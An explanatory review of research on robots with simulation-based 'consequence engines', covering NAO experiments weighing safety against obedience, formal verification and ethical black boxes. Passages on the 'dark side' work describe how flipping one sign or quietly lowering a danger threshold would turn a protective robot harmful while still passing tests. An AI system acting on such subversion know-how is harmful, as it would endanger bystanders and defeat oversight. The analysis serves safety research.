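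The obvious remedy is to simulate changes of course as well, but this multiplies the number of possible paths. Even one change halfway through would mean 900 paths instead of the 30 that the budget allows. If the robot chose again among 30 actions every half second, a ten-second simulation would contain 20 choices and 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible paths. Engineers call this branching set of possibilities a search tree, and no computer can work through all of one this large.

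Blum and colleagues followed only the branches on which the robot never changes its action. They argue that this is acceptable for robots whose controllers react only to the present moment, but warn that it will not scale to robots with more complex behaviour. Adding more robots of the same simple kind barely slows the simulator, but planning jointly for all agents is much harder. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, calculated that the number of samples needed to cover the possible moves of *n* agents over *T* steps grows as 2 to the power of 2*nT*. For six agents, each extra step multiplies that number by 4,096.

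The group suggested sampling paths at random instead of using the fixed grid, and later planners do something similar on much faster hardware. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) used a planner that samples 2,000 paths up to 50 times a second, for a maximum of 100,000 a second. The corridor robot had enough computing capacity for 60. The newer paths are simpler, however, because in Stratton and colleagues' setup the forecast of where people will go depends on past movements and not on the path the robot is considering. The corridor engine simulated the proxies afresh for every action, so it could predict that a proxy would swerve if the robot drove in front of it.

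### Neighbours that the robot knew completely

That ability depended on knowing exactly how a proxy would swerve. The simulated proxies ran the same control code as the real ones, and the group had calibrated their simulated sensors and motors against the real hardware. The motion-capture system broadcast every robot's position 15 times a second with almost no measurement noise. Blum and colleagues acknowledge both advantages and say that a robot would find it difficult to estimate the positions of others with its own camera. The image processing would also take computing time from the simulator.

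They say the proxies stand, at best, for pedestrians absorbed in their phones, who can be avoided without ever noticing, and not for people in general. They defend the simplification by pointing out that very simple models can reproduce how crowds move on a pavement or flee in a panic. But the engine has to predict where one particular person will be in five seconds, and a model that gets the flow of a crowd right can still get that wrong.

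Stratton and colleagues measured that accuracy with 80 volunteers, who worked in pairs, carrying blocks between tables in a 3.5 m square while a robot drove among them. The researchers also used motion capture, so tracking was not the difficulty. Over 4.8 seconds, the predictions were wrong by 0.9 to 1.5 m on average, depending on the method and the laboratory. The most accurate method at both laboratories assumed that people would keep their present speed and direction, much as the corridor engine did. It still missed by about a metre, more than four times the corridor's safety distance, although a person is much bigger and faster than an e-puck.

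Better predictions did not make the people and the robot more productive either. Predictions with the same average error can have quite different effects. For example, a robot that underestimates a person's speed may try to cross in front of them and end up blocking their way.

### When both sides predict

Only one robot in the corridor had an engine. Blum and colleagues expected trouble if two robots ran engines at once, because each engine assumes that the other robot will carry on as it is. Two such robots meeting head-on might both move to the same side, then both move back, as people sometimes do on a pavement. In principle they might never get past each other, or might end up too close, but the group thought small random differences would probably break the deadlock, as they sometimes had with the two proxies in 2014.

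Winfield's colleagues then tried it, first in simulation. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports that the two robots usually passed each other without trouble, but did the pavement dance in between one in ten and one in five trials. In one case, they needed five turns each to get out of it. Winfield wrote that the group was still trying to work out what ended the dance. He also reports five runs with real robots, with four clean passes and one short dance. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* later gives the rate for real robots as one in five, but if that figure rests on the same five runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

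A more elaborate model of the other robot would not necessarily help. If each robot assumed that the other also had a consequence engine and would therefore move aside, both would drive straight on. Each robot's best move depends on what the other does, which depends on what the other expects it to do, so neither can work out how to move by predicting more carefully. People avoid this problem by following conventions, such as keeping to the left, or by making eye contact.

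*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where each person will go, unless it also models how people and robots make room for each other. Without such a model, the robot finds no path through a dense crowd, although people would step aside if it moved forward.

People do not always step aside. Stratton and colleagues scored how much the robot and the volunteers each did to avoid a coming collision, with zero for doing nothing and a negative score for making it more likely. At the University of Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and the volunteers −0.04. At a laboratory in Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 and the volunteers 0.02. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kg and the Michigan robot less than 25 kg. The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, though the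 two groups of volunteers also differed in other ways. At Michigan, the planner that assumed people would do their share to avoid collisions was the worst at predicting what they did.

Stopping does not solve the problem either. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of a cleaning robot at an airport gate that halted in front of passengers. The passengers could not tell whether it was giving way or about to move, so after a moment they walked round it on both sides. Just then it started moving again, into the path of a mother and child, who had to hurry past.

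## The humanoid tests: orders, danger and a one-line change of purpose

Unlike the e-pucks, a robot that works for people has to obey orders, and an order can conflict with the robot's own safety or that of the person who gives it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested a consequence engine that had to settle such conflicts. They put it in a NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall, and used a second NAO as the proxy human.

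Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's three laws as the robot's rules. The first law, on harm to people, was the one the e-puck's rule had closely matched. The second says a robot must obey people unless that would break the first law, and the third says it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The researchers chose these laws because Asimov wrote them specifically for robots, but did not expect anyone to use them in practice.

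### A layer that checks the controller

Most robot controllers have three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as opening the door, and the bottom level turns each task into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth, the ethical layer, which can simulate a proposal from any of the three before the robot acts on it. If there is danger behind the door, the robot can find out when it receives the goal instead of when it reaches for the handle.

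They took the idea of a separate layer from Arkin, whose ethical governor also checks the actions a robot's controller proposes. An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), lists the advantages. Engineers can fit the same layer to different robots and verify it separately. It catches a bad action just before the robot carries it out, and it holds all the data needed to explain a decision afterwards. Owners can also change its rules to suit their circumstances or preferences, though two years later this looked more like a danger.

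The 2016 design includes a module to explain the robot's choices to people in ordinary language, an ability Moor proposed as one test of ethical competence. Vanderelst and Winfield did not build the module, and the layer only logged its internal state for them to inspect.

### From a glance to a prediction

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and contained two small tables, A and B, one of which the experimenters declared dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked both robots. The proxy walked at up to 3 cm per second and the robot at up to 8, so the robot could get ahead of it. The ethical layer ran about once a second.

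The layer first predicted which table the proxy was heading for. It measured the angle between the proxy's gaze and the direction of each table, and chose the table with the smaller angle. This prediction was easy because the experimenters had programmed the proxy to look at the table it was walking to. The method would still choose a table for someone looking at a phone and at neither table.

The robot could walk to either of the two tables or to one of three equally spaced points along the proxy's predicted path. The layer dropped any point that the robot could not reach before the proxy, and considered only the tables if the proxy was standing still. These five candidates are far fewer than the 30 grid points of 2014. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the small number by citing a study of human reasoning, in which the best-fitting model assumed that people weigh no more than two or three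 strategies at a time. But five candidates were enough only because the designers had already worked out that the robot must stand in the proxy's way to rescue it, and had placed three of the candidates on its path.

To simulate a candidate, the layer projected each robot along a straight path at its estimated speed. If the paths brought the robots within 50 cm of each other, it assumed that both would stop there, because their collision avoidance made them do so. Otherwise it assumed that each would reach its destination. This method is much cruder than the e-pucks' simulator and outputs only two final positions.

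The simulation also wrongly showed the proxy walking all the way to the table, whereas the real robots stopped 50 cm short of a table or of each other. The layer's own scoring, explained below, treats 50 cm as a safe distance, so the proxy would have been safe even if the robot had never intervened. The trials therefore tested whether the robot acted correctly on its predictions, not whether it prevented harm.

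### The desirability formula

The layer gives each robot a safety score that depends only on its final distance from the dangerous table. If *d* is that distance in metres, then

safety(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1. The 0.25 is the midpoint, so a robot 25 cm from the danger scores 0.5, and the 10 sets how steeply the curve climbs. A robot scores 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.75 at 36 cm away, 0.92 at 50 cm and almost exactly 1 at a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the midpoint and steepness arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

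A second formula combines the predictions for each action into a single number, its desirability. Let *p* be the person's safety score and *r* the robot's. Let *o* be 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if nobody has given an order.

- If *p* is above 0.75, desirability = *r* + 0.75 × *o*
- If *p* is 0.75 or less, desirability = *p*

A person thus counts as safe if they end up more than 36 cm from the danger. The order and the robot's own safety affect the score only if the person is safe. According to the 2017 paper, the layer overrides the controller if the best action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This threshold stops the robot from repeatedly changing course over tiny differences.

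### The four experiments

The proxy gave its orders through its speech synthesiser, and the robot listened for two sentences, "Go to location A" and "Go to location B". Vanderelst and Winfield ran five trials of each experiment, and the robot followed the ranking of the laws.

| Experiment | Proxy | Order | Dangerous table | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Stood still | None | B, the robot's initial goal | Went to A instead |
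| 2. Obedience | Stood still | Go to B | B | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | Walked towards A | None | A | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |
| 4. Safety against obedience | Walked towards A | Go to B | A | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |

In the second experiment the proxy was safe whatever the robot did, so the first line of the formula applied to both tables. Going to B was dangerous (*r* = 0.08) but obedient (*o* = 1), so it scored 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83. Going to A was safe (*r* = 1) but disobedient (*o* = −1), so it scored 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The robot therefore went to B, despite the danger. Without the order, the scores would have been 0.08 for B and 1 for A, which is why it went to A in the first experiment.

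In the fourth experiment, a robot that obeyed would have let the proxy reach the dangerous table, for a score of 0.08. If the robot could instead stand 50 cm from the table and stop the proxy a metre from it, the proxy would be safe, and the robot would score 0.92 for its own safety and lose 0.75 for disobeying. That leaves 0.17, which is better than 0.08, so the robot disobeyed. The result also confirms that 0.75 multiplies the order term. If the formula subtracted it instead, the rescue would score 0.92 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.83, and the robot would have obeyed.

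The 2016 version reports a control in which table B was dangerous and table A was safe. The proxy again walked to A and ordered the robot to B, and this time the robot obeyed. Its disobedience in the fourth experiment was therefore due to the danger to the proxy, not simply the proxy's movement.

The numbers do not fit the 0.2 margin, however. A rescue that breaks an order can score at most 0.25, and leaving the proxy to reach the table scores 0.08, so the rescue can lead by at most 0.17. A robot following the printed rule would therefore have obeyed its order. The 2016 version describes the margin differently, as the gap between the best and the worst action. The worst action in the fourth experiment was probably to walk to the dangerous table and block the proxy from there, which scores 0.08 − 0.75 = −0.67. That makes the gap about 0.84, so the robot intervenes, as reported.

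### Where the ranking breaks down

Vanderelst and Winfield say that their formula makes the robot consider its own safety only if this leads to neither harm nor disobedience. That was true in the cases they tried, where the person was either well away from the danger or heading straight for it. It is not true at every distance, because the formula scores an action that leaves the person in danger by the person's safety, but scores a rescue by the robot's safety, and then compares the two scores.

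If nobody has given an order, the robot would attempt a rescue only if it would end up farther from the danger than the person would have, because both distances are scored on the same curve. A person walking to the dangerous table would end up at zero distance, so any rescue would score higher. But a person walking to a shelf 30 cm from the danger would score 0.62. If the robot could stop them only by standing 20 cm from the danger, the rescue would score 0.38 and the robot would not intervene. It would be putting its own safety ahead of the person's, the reverse of what Asimov's laws require.

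An order makes the problem worse. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which the robot can always stop the person at a safe distance while staying 50 cm from the danger, but has to disobey an order to do it.

| Person's final distance from the danger if the robot obeys | Score for obeying | Score for the rescue | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.08 | 0.17 | Rescue |
| 10 cm | 0.18 | 0.17 | Obey |
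| 20 cm | 0.38 | 0.17 | Obey |
| 30 cm | 0.62 | 0.17 | Obey |

The robot disobeys its order to rescue the person only if the person would otherwise end up within about 9 cm of the danger. Even a robot that could rescue the person from a completely safe distance would obey its order if the person were going to stop more than 14 cm from the danger. The fourth experiment tested only the top row.

The 2016 version avoids this by scoring actions differently. If there is no order and the person is safe, it adds the two safety scores. In all other cases it uses the person's score alone. A safe person contributes more than 0.75 to the total, and an action that leaves someone in danger never scores more than 0.75, so the person's safety takes priority at every distance. Obedience gets no score, but if nobody is in danger, an order makes all the actions score about the same, and the layer leaves the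 controller to carry it out.

Nallur remarks that testing whether this robot's ethical sense is correct takes expensive and careful experiments. This fault can be found in ten minutes by examining the formula, whereas more trials with the same two tables would not have revealed it. Winfield's 2014 rule does not have the fault, because it used the robot's own danger only to break ties.

### Two people at once

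The 2016 version also reports a test in which two proxies walked to different tables, both dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield thought it sensible to save the one nearer to danger first and then try to save the other. When they gave the proxies different speeds, the robot went to the slower one, which was farther from danger and could have waited longer for help.

The designers had not foreseen this. The layer added up the safety of both proxies and looked for the single action with the best total. It did not plan a second rescue after the first, so it could not take into account that the slower proxy would still be there to save. The formula had worked with one proxy, but with two it produced behaviour that the designers said people could regard as unethical. They concluded that robots of this kind need formal verification.

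With both proxies at the same speed, random variation decided which one the robot went to. Winfield reports five trials of the dilemma with NAOs, and in three the robot set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other. He calls it "pathologically indecisive", as the e-puck had been in 2014. The switching is further evidence that the robot used the 2016 margin, which compares the best action with the worst and does nothing to prevent such changes. A rule that the best action must beat the next best by 0.2 would have discouraged them.

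### Simulation as an addition to logic

Most earlier designs for ethical robots, including Arkin's, used logic to check proposed actions against ethical constraints written as symbolic statements. Vanderelst and Winfield compare this to "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the early approach that treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Their main argument for simulation comes from psychology. They cite research finding that people do not reason mainly by applying rules to abstract symbols, and argue that the simulation theory of cognition allows for richer mental representations than any other current theory.

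The 2016 version also compares simulation with prediction by association, in which a stored table or a trained neural network links each action to its usual result. Association takes less computing, but it lacks simulation's advantage in situations that nobody foresaw.

The experiments do not settle either argument. Vanderelst and Winfield did not run a logic-based robot in the same arena, and a programmer could have covered all four experiments with a few rules about two tables. The choice between the two lines of the formula is itself a rule. The NAO also modelled a person only as a position, a speed, a guessed destination, and a preference for having orders followed.

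Vanderelst and Winfield think the field is too young to dismiss any method, and they offer simulation as an addition to logic rather than a replacement for it. Simulation and logic also combine well. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the simulator but replaced the formula with logical rules, partly because people find a single number hard to interpret.

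### Models of people for limited jobs

Vanderelst and Winfield say the model of the human is potentially the hardest part of the layer to build. They believe it can still be built for robots with limited jobs, such as driverless cars, personal assistants and military robots, because the model only has to be as complex as the robot and its work require. In the 2016 version, they make the same argument about ethical rules, reasoning that a good driver is easier to define than a good person.

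They support this by citing robots that other groups had built. One robotic shop assistant predicted when to approach a customer, and a nursing robot called RIBA used a model of the body to estimate how comfortable a patient was while it lifted her. None of these examples is military, and they are a poor guide to combat. A customer has little reason to mislead a shop assistant about whether she wants help, whereas people in combat have good reason to behave in ways that the other side's model does not predict. Once they learn how a robot predicts their destination, they can mislead it by looking one way and walking another.

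The 2016 version sets two conditions for using the layer outside a laboratory. Designers must be able to state the desired behaviour as a rule about consequences, and the robot must be able to predict those consequences well enough. Its example is a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine, an idea the Andersons first proposed. If she refuses, the robot keeps reminding her only when the predicted harm of missing the dose, or the benefit of taking it, is large enough. This example meets both conditions, but the robot has nothing to simulate because the predictions come from a health worker or a database.

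The robot can also ask people what they intend. In some of the NAO experiments Winfield describes, the robot called out "danger!" to the proxy. If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of the proxy from irresponsible to responsible and let the proxy walk on. This would help with the person climbing into a hole to repair a pipe, if they hear the warning and answer honestly.

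### The shell game

In a 2014 radio interview, the BBC presenter Justin Webb asked Winfield whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield said yes. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he admits he had not realised at the time how easy it would be.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) uses an imagined shell game to show how easily an ethical robot can be turned into an unethical one. In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player bets on which. Here the player has a robot assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision lets it see the ball. If the player is about to choose a wrong cup, Walter points to the right one.

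In the laboratory, two circles on the floor replaced the cups, and a NAO chose one by walking onto it. The experimenters told the robot, but not the proxy, which circle was correct. About once a second, the ethical layer compared five candidate actions: doing nothing, walking to either circle, or pointing to either circle. It predicted the proxy's choice from its direction of movement and assumed that the proxy would go wherever the robot pointed, as the proxy was programmed to do.

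The layer scored both robots with the same sigmoid as before, but *d* was now the distance from the wrong circle. When the proxy was walking to the wrong circle, it scored 0.08 if the robot did nothing and close to 1 if the robot pointed to the correct circle, because the proxy would then turn round. How the layer used these scores depended on one line of code.

| Robot | Value of an action | If the proxy headed for the correct circle | If the proxy headed for the wrong circle |
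|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *p* | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct circle, and the proxy switched |
| Competitive | *r* | Went to the correct circle itself and blocked the proxy | Went to the correct circle and let the proxy lose |
| Aggressive | −*p* | Pointed to the wrong circle, and the proxy switched | Did nothing |

Each robot behaved the same way in all three repetitions. The ethical and aggressive robots' programs differ by a single minus sign. The competitive robot's program contains no prize. The robot looked greedy because it went to the correct circle, but it went there because that was the best available place to get away from the wrong one.

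Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", and the design of the layer explains why. The simulator predicts that if the robot points left, the proxy will go left, which is true whether the robot is set to help or to cheat. The robot's purpose matters only when the evaluation function ranks the predicted outcomes. Improving the simulator therefore makes the robot better at whatever the evaluation function rewards. A robot that could model people's fears and weaknesses could use that model to look after them better or to hurt them more effectively.

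### A compromised machine

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong outside the laboratory. A manufacturer might build in subtly unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated in its diesel emissions tests. If the settings are adjustable, a user or engineer might choose bad ones, by mistake or on purpose. The third is hacking, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk. An attacker could, for example, change the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons.

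The two researchers argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules govern everything they do. Their experiment supports only part of this, because they had written the program and could edit it freely. It showed how little an attacker would have to change after breaking in, but didn't test how hard breaking in would be. An attacker who could rewrite the evaluation function could probably rewrite the ordinary controller as well.

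A consequence engine does give that attacker more capability. A reactive robot with its obstacle avoidance reversed would drive at whatever came within range of its sensors, while a robot with a consequence engine could predict where a person was going and cut them off. But this ability comes from the simulator, so a corridor robot that predicts people's movements purely for safety would be open to the same misuse, even though it would not be considered an ethical robot.

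Reversing a sign is also a crude attack that anyone watching the robot would soon notice. A smaller change could be harder to detect. The 2017 formula counts a person as in danger if their safety score is 0.75 or less, and the lowest possible score is 0.08. If somebody lowered the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.05, the robot would never class anyone as in danger. It would still protect itself and obey orders, so it would pass the first two experiments, but in the third and fourth it would let the proxy walk to the dangerous table.

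The same applies to an armed robot that simulates its attacks. To limit civilian casualties, it would need to predict where civilians will be when a weapon lands, and those predictions would be just as useful to someone who wanted to kill civilians. An enemy who captured the robot would also get its simulator. The robot's own side could loosen the limit on acceptable casualties by editing a number.

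### Why the authors turn to governance

Vanderelst and Winfield consider several technical defences and find none sufficient. Designers could fix the ethical rules so that neither users nor engineers can alter them, but the robot would lose the adaptability that Vanderelst and Winfield listed as an advantage in 2016. Encryption could protect the rules from hackers, but a determined attacker might steal the keys. No technical measure would stop a dishonest manufacturer, although the fear of being found out might. Standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, could encourage good practice.

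*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* also suggests that a robot could connect to a secure server to confirm that nobody has tampered with its rules. In the 2016 version of the paper, a robot that failed this check would shut down, but in the 2018 version it would switch off its ethical rules and keep running. That may be reasonable for a robot whose ordinary controller is safe enough alone. It would be a poor choice for a weapon, because an attacker could remove its restraints by making the check fail. A weapon that shut down instead would be safer for bystanders, but an enemy could disable it by jamming its connection.

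Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that regulation and legislation are also needed, because engineering cannot guarantee that a robot's ethics will stay as its designers intended. They regard robots as tools and hold that people are always responsible for what robots do, even robots with explicit ethics. They note that some law already applies, including national and international law on the use of robots as weapons, but they expect robots to develop beyond what the existing rules cover.

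In the 2016 version, they still advocated ethical robots, as long as governance backed by law prevented misuse. By the 2018 version, they doubted that it was wise to build ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure.

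He did not give up the research. In his replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, which Poulsen and colleagues published in 2019, he says that if such machines ever became practical, they should undergo tougher verification and validation than other robots before being certified as safe. He also says they should operate under closer regulatory oversight.

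## Proving that the decision rules are followed

The NAO robot passed every trial with one proxy human and then went to the wrong proxy when there were two. More trials might have revealed other faults, but no number of trials covers every case. A mathematical proof can, as long as people can completely describe what the proof is about. They can do this for the rules for choosing between predicted outcomes, though not for a crowded corridor. Winfield and two specialists in formal verification, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool, therefore separated the rules from the simulator and tried to prove that the robot follows the rules.

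### Model checking on a grid

The proof used model checking. A model checker is a program that follows another program through every run it could make and tests a stated property along the way. If the property fails, the checker reports the run that broke it. If the property holds in every run, the checker has proved it for that model. The number of different situations has to be finite, which rules out robots moving smoothly across a floor.

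For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, the three researchers rewrote the engine from the hole experiment in Java, the language their checker could handle, and replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two people started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

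For each action, the new engine first adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes for people, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From these it keeps the ones that are least bad for the robot. The controller then takes the remaining action that ends closest to its goal. In the example of the hole, this leads to the same choices as Winfield's original rule.

The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole. A person could fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot, because the robot could not get past it in one straight move. The researchers therefore proved a narrower claim, which held for both people. If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that this person has fallen in.

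They then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM found that the first person never fell in and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

The two results are compatible because the proved property applies only when the robot has a safe path. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second person. The property still holds even though the robot's own move made that person unreachable. The researchers say the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

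The researchers list the underlying problem among their limitations, which is that the engine simulates one action at a time and so cannot tell when an action will leave it with only bad ones to choose from. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) likewise criticises governors and consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a robot's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable. The researchers also acknowledge that strict precedence, as in Winfield's original rule, can make a robot destroy itself to spare someone a slight harm, and that the engine judged a given outcome as equally bad in every context.

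PRISM's figures are weak evidence of how real robots behave. The robot on the grid always saved at least one person, whereas the e-puck often saved neither. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, which the robot could cross in a single step.

They got a more general result by removing the grid and checking the engine alone. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into it, the person collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the person in the hole only if it predicted the same for the other three. It selected an action that it predicted would put the robot in the hole only if it predicted that each alternative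 would do the same or harm the person.

### A program that people and a checker can read

The 2015 proof covered the Java version, not the Python program that had controlled the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues, a group that included all three researchers, rebuilt the NAO's ethical layer to bring the proof closer to the robot's own code and to let people read the robot's reasons.

The NAO robot's decisions were written as a belief-desire-intention program, which stores beliefs (information that may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). The names come from a philosophical theory of human reasoning, but in the program they only label stored data. The program also has rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if every available task leaves the person in danger, ask for a rescue plan". The NAO's program needed only beliefs and rules.

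That rule addresses a weakness of the earlier robots, whose ordinary controllers had to generate the rescue actions. A controller that does this already contains some of the ethics, so the ethical layer is harder to test separately. In the new design, the controller generates only its own tasks. If all of them would leave the person too close to danger, a planner inside the ethical layer adds three interception points like those in the earlier NAO trials, starting with the earliest one the robot can reach in time. Bremner and colleagues admit that this method works only for their test case.

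The simulator reports each outcome measure separately, and the rules compare two tasks at a time, in this order:

1. Prefer the task that keeps the person further from danger.
2. If there is no difference, prefer the task that takes the robot closer to the place it was ordered to go.
3. If there is still no difference, prefer the task that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If the tasks are still equal, prefer a longer wait at the interception point when the person is far from danger, and a shorter walk when the person is close to it.

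The first three rules are Asimov's laws. The fourth is practical, because arriving early leaves room for prediction errors and a NAO robot may fall over when it walks. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both are good enough, which in most trials meant keeping the person at least 1.5 m from danger. The robot's safety can therefore never outweigh a real difference in the person's safety, whereas it could under the earlier summed score.

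Separate measures also make model checking possible, because each comparison has only three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. With a score, the checker would have to try a huge number of possible values.

### The trials

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer with two NAOs in the same arena as before. Table A was dangerous and table B was safe.

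| Trial | Proxy | Robot's task | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | Go to A (its own goal) | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | Go to A (an order) | Went to A |
| Rescue | Walked towards A | Go to B (its own goal) | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | Walked towards A | Go to A (an order) | Stopped the proxy, then went to A |
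| Rescue with rule 4 | Walked towards A | Go to B (its own goal) | Waited in the proxy's path, stopped it, then went to B |

The robot followed the ranking each time, but the paper describes only one run of each trial, which it calls representative, and gives no success rates.

In the third trial, the robot misjudged how long the walk would take and met the proxy from the side instead of standing in its path. It still stopped the proxy because it replanned about once a second. In the fifth, rule 4 made the robot choose a point further along the path, where it would have longer to wait. It got there in time to stand in the way, but the proxy came much closer to the danger before stopping. The group had to shrink the danger zone from 1 m to 50 cm for this trial because the arena was otherwise too small for the rule to work.

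### What the checker proved

A translator turned the Python rules into a model that the checker could explore. The checker then supplied every possible combination of beliefs and comparison results and tested three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws:

- If the chosen task leaves the person in significant danger, the alternative would have left them in greater danger.
- If the chosen task takes the robot further from where it was ordered to go, the alternative would have put the person in more danger.
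- If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would have been worse for the person or for the order.

The model had 1,192 states when there were two tasks to choose from, and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the group gave up after a week.

The trouble arose partly because the checker was also testing impossible cases, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. No task is best in such a circle, so the robot would choose nothing. The group added the assumption that this never happens, arguing informally that distances between real objects cannot produce it. The proofs then succeeded, but the model had 1.7 million states and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours, more than 5,000 times as long as with one fewer task.

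In the rescue trials, the robot chose among five tasks: the two tables and the three interception points. The group considers three tasks enough for the check because the planner adds three, but the rules compare those three with the controller's two. This gap is probably harmless because the program selects a task only if it beats each of the others, so a property about any two tasks should hold however many there are. However, the checker did not confirm this reasoning.

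### Where the proof stops

The proof covers one step in a longer process.

| Step | Example of an error | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Track the robots and tables | The cameras are misaligned | No |
| Predict where the person is going | The person is heading for the other table | No |
| Simulate each task | The robot walks more slowly than predicted | No |
| Compare two tasks on one measure | The code prefers the smaller distance from danger | No |
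| Choose a task from the comparisons | The robot obeys an order when it should rescue | Yes |
| Carry out the task | The robot falls over | No |

If the robot wrongly predicts that a person is walking to the safe table, it will let them walk into danger, and all three properties will still hold. Bremner and colleagues accept this. They say no one can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

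The fourth row concerns the code that decides which of two tasks keeps the person further from danger. The checker did not examine this code but tried all three possible answers. If a programmer had written the comparison backwards, the robot would have steered people towards danger and the proof would have come out the same. This mistake is easy to make. The paper's own printed definition, read literally, selects the task that leaves the person closer to danger, although the trials show that the robot's code had the comparison the right way round.

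The proof also applies to a translation of the Python program rather than to the program as it runs. The group recommends building a checker that works on Python directly.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* proposes making this division of labour permanent. Several modules would each supply evidence about one kind of harm, and a central set of rules, which engineers could verify separately, would make the decision. One reason for having several modules is that simulation predicts some harms badly. It can estimate whether a person will hit a wall, but not whether a robot is undermining the person's free will, and it would struggle to predict how private information might spread within a family.

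### Correct rules that give the wrong answer

A robot can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, say the 2019 proof showed that the program followed its ranking, but not that the ranking matched the values of the people affected.

They give an example from their own work, a program for a smart home that could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights to see their way out. This made the lights a bad consequence that served as a means to a good one, so the program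 ruled out the evacuation.

The program had applied the principle correctly, and each number looked reasonable. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the design without noticing the problem. The designers could not agree on how to fix it.

They propose checking specific scenarios as well as the general rules, for example that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. They had already done this for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Its rules ranked harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if there was no empty field. This method covers only the scenarios that somebody thinks of, so it has the same difficulty with unforeseen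 situations as static rules.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another check, which the Andersons advocate. They give the machine and a professional ethicist the same dilemma and compare the two choices.

### The ethical black box

Since no proof covers the robot's beliefs, investigators need a way to find out afterwards what it believed. In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed an ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends that every robot have one to record what its sensors detected, its motors did and its software decided. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should store the internal states of the ethical governor, so that investigators can discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

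Bremner and colleagues built a log into the NAO's ethical layer. About once a second, it recorded the robots' positions, the tasks under consideration, every outcome measure, the program's beliefs, the rule it applied and the results of the comparisons. The group used these logs to explain the robot's decisions in the five trials. If the robot had failed to rescue the proxy, the log would have shown whether the robot had predicted the wrong table or chosen badly despite a correct prediction.

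*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such recorders, covering accidents and near misses. The 2017 paper had left open what data to record, how often, and how to protect the privacy of the people recorded. Privacy matters because data detailed enough to explain a care robot's mistake would also show how its patient spent the day.

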